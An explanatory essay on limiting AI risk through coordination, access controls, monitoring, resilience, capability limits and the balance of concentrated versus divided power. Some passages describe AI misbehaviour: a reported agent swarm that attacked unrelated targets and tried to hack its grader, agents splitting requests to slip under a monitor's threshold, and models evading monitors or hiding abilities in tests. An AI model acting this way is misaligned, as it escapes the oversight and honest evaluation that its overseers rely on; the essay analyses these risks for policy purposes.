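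Laboratories probably complied partly because the request covered two clearly described types of experiment and would delay their work by only months, until scientists could meet. It probably also helped that many of the people involved knew one another. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* reports that about eighty scientists at a summer school in Sicily in 1971 stayed up until midnight drinking beer and discussing the hazards of genetic engineering with Berg. The owners of competing AI agents may not know who else can take the same step, and a delay of months could harm them far more. The scientists also decided largely among themselves, although an escaped microbe would have endangered people who had no say.

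Laboratories could still run the experiments during the moratorium. A group of AI agents can block an action until enough members approve it, for example by keeping a dangerous file on a server that releases it only after three of five agents have signed the request. Whoever controls the server can still act alone, unless the group divides that control too. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that rival powers could hand enforcement to "treaty bots", AI systems built to carry out an agreement. Each side would worry that the other had hidden something in the code, so Bostrom and Shulman propose that the less capable side design the system and the more capable side inspect it. This works only if the less capable side can build a good enough system.

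## Limiting who can act and how much an act can destroy

A server that releases a file only after three agents sign for it stops even an agent that ignores every vote, by withholding the file. Remedies like this work whatever an agent wants. Each changes one of three quantities: the number $N$ of agents able to carry out a harmful act, the chance $p$ that each does, or the harm $h$ that one act causes. When acts are rare, expected harm is about $Nph$, so halving any of the three halves the expected harm.

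That changes once acts are common. If a thousand agents each have a 1% yearly chance of releasing a dangerous file, at least one will almost certainly release it within a year. Halving either the number of agents or each agent's chance of acting still leaves a 99.3% chance of a release. Reducing that chance to 50% would require cutting the number of agents to 69. But halving the damage a release can do still halves the expected harm.

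### Fewer agents able to act

A developer that keeps a model's weights on its own servers can turn customers away, watch what they ask for and switch the model off. It loses these powers once somebody publishes or steals the weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) estimates that open-weight models, which anyone can download, are 3 to 12 months behind the strongest closed ones.

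Restricting access to the strongest models mostly delays the risk. Suppose five developers each have a model that could help someone start a pandemic, and each has a 0.1% chance per year of letting someone use it that way. The total risk is about 0.5% a year. If an open model then gives 100,000 people the same ability, and each has a one-in-a-million chance per year of using it, the risk rises to about 10% a year. Delaying the open release by a year avoids the extra risk for only that year, unless somebody uses the time to prepare.

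Developers can do more by removing a dangerous ability before release. Users can strip most safeguards from an open model fairly easily by retraining it. According to Casper and Mindermann, the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove is filtering the training data so that the model never learns the dangerous material. They also want developers to retrain their own models for harm before release, to see what a malicious user could achieve.

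A rival can copy what a model can do without stealing its weights. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers, which it can collect as a paying customer. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. If the agencies are right, developers need to check their customers as well as guard their weights, and selling a strong model to the public shortens the time before others match it.

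Access controls also work only if someone can cut an agent off. Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026) reports a warning by the writer Dean Ball about future agents whose weights will be spread out, so that nobody can switch them off in one place. No developer could cut off such an agent, but the companies that own the computers it runs on might be able to.

### A lower chance that each one acts

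Common safety standards could make every developer's agents less dangerous. In September 2026, six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is voluntary and creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*).

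Voluntary standards may attract the developers that need them least. Suppose five careful developers each have a 1% yearly chance of causing a disaster and a sixth has a 10% chance. The chance of at least one disaster in a year is then 14.4%. A standard that halves each signer's risk lowers this to 12.2% if only the careful five sign, and to 9.7% if only the sixth signs.

A law could bind the sixth developer. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, limit how fast AI systems improve themselves, and pace AI development more generally. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, had described the evaluators two months earlier in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wants outsiders to have the access of an employee, much as some bank supervisors do, so that they can check whether a company keeps its promises.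 Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, but the arrangement is harder to extend to a developer that doesn't want them.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that an unrestrained commercial race is dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race that Amodei wants to slow. A rule that slows everyone could preserve the leader's advantage even if the leader proposes it sincerely.

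Leading developers can also help the others catch up on safety, which is the most efficient way to improve everyone's protection when it depends on the least careful agent. Amodei calls Anthropic's version of this a "Race to the Top", in which it publishes safety methods for other companies to adopt and competes for staff by being responsible. He says companies become much more interested in a safety practice when recruits who turned them down tell them it drew them to Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence to lead the race on safety, and so makes its rivals move faster in both.

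Sharing methods does little good if developers don't use them. Casper and Mindermann report that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and conclude that developers need stronger incentives and accountability. Among firms already using AI, only one in five had a mature way of governing autonomous agents, according to a Deloitte survey cited in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026).

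Monitoring can catch some of what standards miss if it looks at groups of agents. Amodei describes an incident involving OpenAI and the software platform Hugging Face, in which a swarm of agents attacked targets unrelated to its task and tried to hack the program grading it. Some agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet. That forecast is one executive's judgement. The incident is better evidence that agents can combine in ways a monitor might overlook. If a monitor flags any agent that makes ten suspicious requests, a thousand agents can make nine each, 9,000 in total, without being flagged. Casper and Mindermann recommend monitoring agents collectively and giving each a traceable identity.

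### Less harm from each act

The Singapore report made societal resilience a separate priority in 2026 because growing misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention alone was not enough. Jackson, of the research organisation RAND, draws a similar conclusion from Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". Perrow argued that in complex systems, small failures combine in ways nobody foresees. When the parts are tightly linked, with little spare time or capacity, a failure spreads before operators can respond. AI agents add speed and unpredictability to systems that already have this problem, so Jackson expects accidents to become routine.

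The practical response is to keep backups that agents cannot reach, manual ways to run essential services, and links that operators can cut. These measures help whether an agent was mistaken or reckless, and they work even if nobody has identified the agent.

Resilience measures also benefit whoever pays for them. Jackson argues that a country or company that manages accidents well could overtake one that adopted advanced AI earlier. Suppose the first country gains 100 a year from AI and loses 40 to accidents, while the second starts two years later, gains the same and loses 10. The second catches up six years after the first started, and then pulls ahead. A country that holds back from a dangerous act gets no such benefit for itself, so resilience may be easier to bring about than restraint.

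Defenders gain most if they get new models before attackers do. According to Casper and Mindermann, new models have raised the number of real flaws found in some critical software by over 1,000%. Whether that helps or hurts depends on who finds the flaws first. Suppose a new model can find 100 flaws in a program, and its maintainers, given early access, fix half of the remaining flaws each month. If an open model with the same ability appears after three months, 12 or 13 flaws are left, and an attacker needs only one. After twelve months, probably none are left. The current gap between closed and open models spans this range, so in this example it could be too short or comfortably long. Users who don't install the fixes stay exposed either way. Early access also increases the number of places the model could leak from.

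To guard against biological attacks, the Singapore report recommends screening commercial orders for synthetic DNA worldwide. This adds a check at a step many attackers have to go through, whichever model advised them. Slack and backups help much less once a contagious disease is spreading.

### Policing a vulnerable world

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which introduced the thought experiment of an easily made nuclear bomb, considers four ways to protect a civilization from such a technology: restricting technological development, changing people's motives, establishing extremely effective preventive policing, and establishing effective global governance.

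Halting technological development in general would have to cover every country and last indefinitely, and it would give up enormous benefits. Bostrom sees more promise in slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Changing people's motives would have to work almost perfectly, because halving the number willing to destroy a city from 800 to 400 would still leave enough to destroy most large cities.

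Preventive policing means stopping people before they act. Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag", a collar with cameras and microphones. AI systems would interpret the recordings and alert officers to anything suspicious. In a world of eight billion, even a system that classified 99.9% of people correctly would flag about eight million innocent people along with nearly all of the 800 guilty people, so only about one suspect in 10,000 would be guilty.

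A government could also turn the system against its opponents, who would find it very hard to organise in secret. Bostrom acknowledges that surveillance on this scale could entrench a tyranny. But he argues that if a technology lets anyone destroy a city, a society without such policing may not survive, and building the surveillance system after the technology is discovered might take too long. Someone who thinks such a technology is unlikely can reasonably judge the surveillance to be the greater danger.

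Monitoring AI agents is less intrusive than monitoring people, at least when a developer hosts the agents and can record what they do. But those records contain users' messages and files. Monitoring an agent on a private computer is harder, because someone would have to monitor the computer, which in practice means monitoring its owner.

Police cannot restrain governments, so Bostrom looks to global governance for dangers that states create themselves, such as arms races. *Altman Sees Superintelligence Arriving in a Couple of Years*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that Altman has called for a global body for AI and compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency. The comparison is imperfect because nuclear inspectors track scarce physical material, while a model is a file. Inspectors could count chips and visit data centres, but they would learn less about what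 a model can do. A world body strong enough to stop any state would also be dangerous if one faction captured it.

### A limit on how far AI may exceed people

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed a narrower form of coordination in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. Developers would agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, but a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before crossing each limit.

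Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. If $q_i$ is the probability the model gave to the $i$-th word that actually came next, then over $n$ words

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln q_i\right).$$

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and one that gives it one in four has a perplexity of 4. Lower perplexity is better. The logarithm of perplexity is called the loss.

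Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, had made the case for the measure a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He argues that intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of data, and that other training methods mostly harness it. He published OpenAI's own scores even though they help competitors judge its position. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) observes that the measure has kept tracking progress while many benchmarks became obsolete.

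Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, welcomed the idea on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and published Anthropic's loss curve in return. Kaplan nevertheless sees three drawbacks in using loss as a limit.

The measure covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The model then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and gets feedback on its results. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网科技, gives two examples from Kaplan. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 for general capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, although it was the weaker model.

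A developer could also make its loss look worse without weakening the model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*: a model trained never to produce the letter Z gives words containing it a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would spot that trick. Subtler changes to the training data or to how a model divides up text would be harder to judge, because it may be unclear whether they count as cheating.

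Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. A badly chosen limit could therefore lower capability somewhat while raising $p$.

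Lawmakers have met a version of this problem before. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that lawmakers were planning AI laws around larger pretraining as the path to more capable systems, just as companies were turning to other methods. Caputo also cited evidence that pretraining might be reaching its limits. That looks less likely now, because Larsen and colleagues describe a remarkable acceleration in OpenAI's curve over the past year.

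Kaplan would keep the measure but add three others: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These come closer to measuring what makes an agent dangerous. They may be harder to compare between companies, and a model that can evade monitors might also hide that ability in a test.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, reads it as "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". Larsen and colleagues are more favourable and would support even a simple perplexity limit if a reasonable third party judged compliance, because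 developers could improve the standard later.

#### One developer outside the agreement

Suppose every leading developer stops at the agreed limit except one, which is six months behind and keeps going. It reaches the limit after six months, and after another six it is six months ahead of the others. Until it catches up, the agreement puts the signatories at little disadvantage. After that, they have to persuade it to stop, force it to stop, or resume development themselves.

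Larsen and colleagues point out that developers would go on discovering better training methods during the pause without using them. A company that then broke the limit could quickly make up much of the lost progress. This may discourage an outsider, which could not expect to keep its lead for long. But if the agreement collapsed, capability would jump suddenly, leaving little time to test the new models. The unused methods could also leak to the outsider. Larsen and colleagues would therefore limit progress on training methods too, though such a limit seems much harder to verify than one on finished models.

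The outsider may not need to cross the limit. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that later training alone could turn existing pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers, which could then help build more capable successors.

An agreement can reduce the chance of a disaster even if one developer refuses to sign. Suppose four signatories would each have a 1% yearly chance of causing a disaster with models above the limit, and the outsider has a 5% chance. Without the agreement, the chance of at least one disaster is 8.7%. With it, the chance is 5%, assuming that models below the limit are safe. However, the outsider now has the most capable models to itself, and the agents that might have held it back are weaker. If it publishes its weights, anyone can use those models despite the limit.

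OpenAI says it wants shared rules so that cautious developers don't fall behind, and that pausing its most capable models in September had "a real competitive cost". A national law could bind a domestic developer that stays outside those rules. For developers abroad, Amodei suggests negotiating with China while keeping controls on exports to it, and acknowledges that compliance would be hard to verify.

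### Fewer agents with more power

Every restriction on who may have the strongest models gives a larger share of power to those who still have them. The effect on total risk depends on which harmful acts need a large share of power. In the earlier model of share and harm, releasing a contagious disease does the same damage whatever the agent's share, while an attempt to seize control does damage proportional to the square of that share.

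Suppose there are $N$ equal agents. Each has a one-in-a-million yearly chance of releasing the disease and a 1% chance of trying to seize control. Expected harm, as a fraction of total destruction, is then roughly

$$\frac{N}{1{,}000{,}000} + \frac{0.01}{N}.$$

| Number of agents | Harm from releases | Harm from seizing control | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 1% | about 1% |
| 10 | 0.001% | 0.1% | 0.101% |
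| 100 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.02% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.001% | 0.101% |
| 10,000 | about 1% | 0.0001% | about 1% |

Concentrating power in fewer agents lowers the total risk until a hundred remain, then raises it. The numbers are invented, but the tradeoff holds more widely. The best number of agents is the square root of the ratio of the second chance to the first. Stronger defences make it safer to leave power divided. If they cut the damage from a release tenfold, the best number rises to about 316. It falls to about 32 if releasing a disease becomes ten times as tempting or as easy.

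Supporters of concentration can also argue that a few agents are easier to inspect. Evaluators could work inside five companies but not inside ten thousand. If inspection made the remaining agents a hundred times less likely to try to seize control, the best number of agents in the example would fall from 100 to 10. Amodei also argues that democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, so he cares about who holds the power as well as how many do.

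Opponents can reply that the remaining top agents may become more likely to misuse their position as rivals disappear, and that inspectors may come to depend on the companies they inspect. OpenAI itself credits competition with helping to prevent a concentration of power. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how China would react if the United States gained an overwhelming lead, and why anyone should assume the United States would still control AI that powerful. A rival that expects to be shut out for good has a strong reason to strike early, which would raise the risk while power is becoming concentrated.

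Reducing one of the two dangers doesn't always increase the other. Filtering virus research out of the training data of open models, or screening DNA orders, reduces the number of agents able to start a pandemic while leaving many agents strong enough to resist a takeover. Withholding the strongest models leaves fewer agents able to do either. It makes most sense when a dangerous ability can't be separated from general skill. Hacking may be one such ability, since attackers and defenders use the same knowledge of software.
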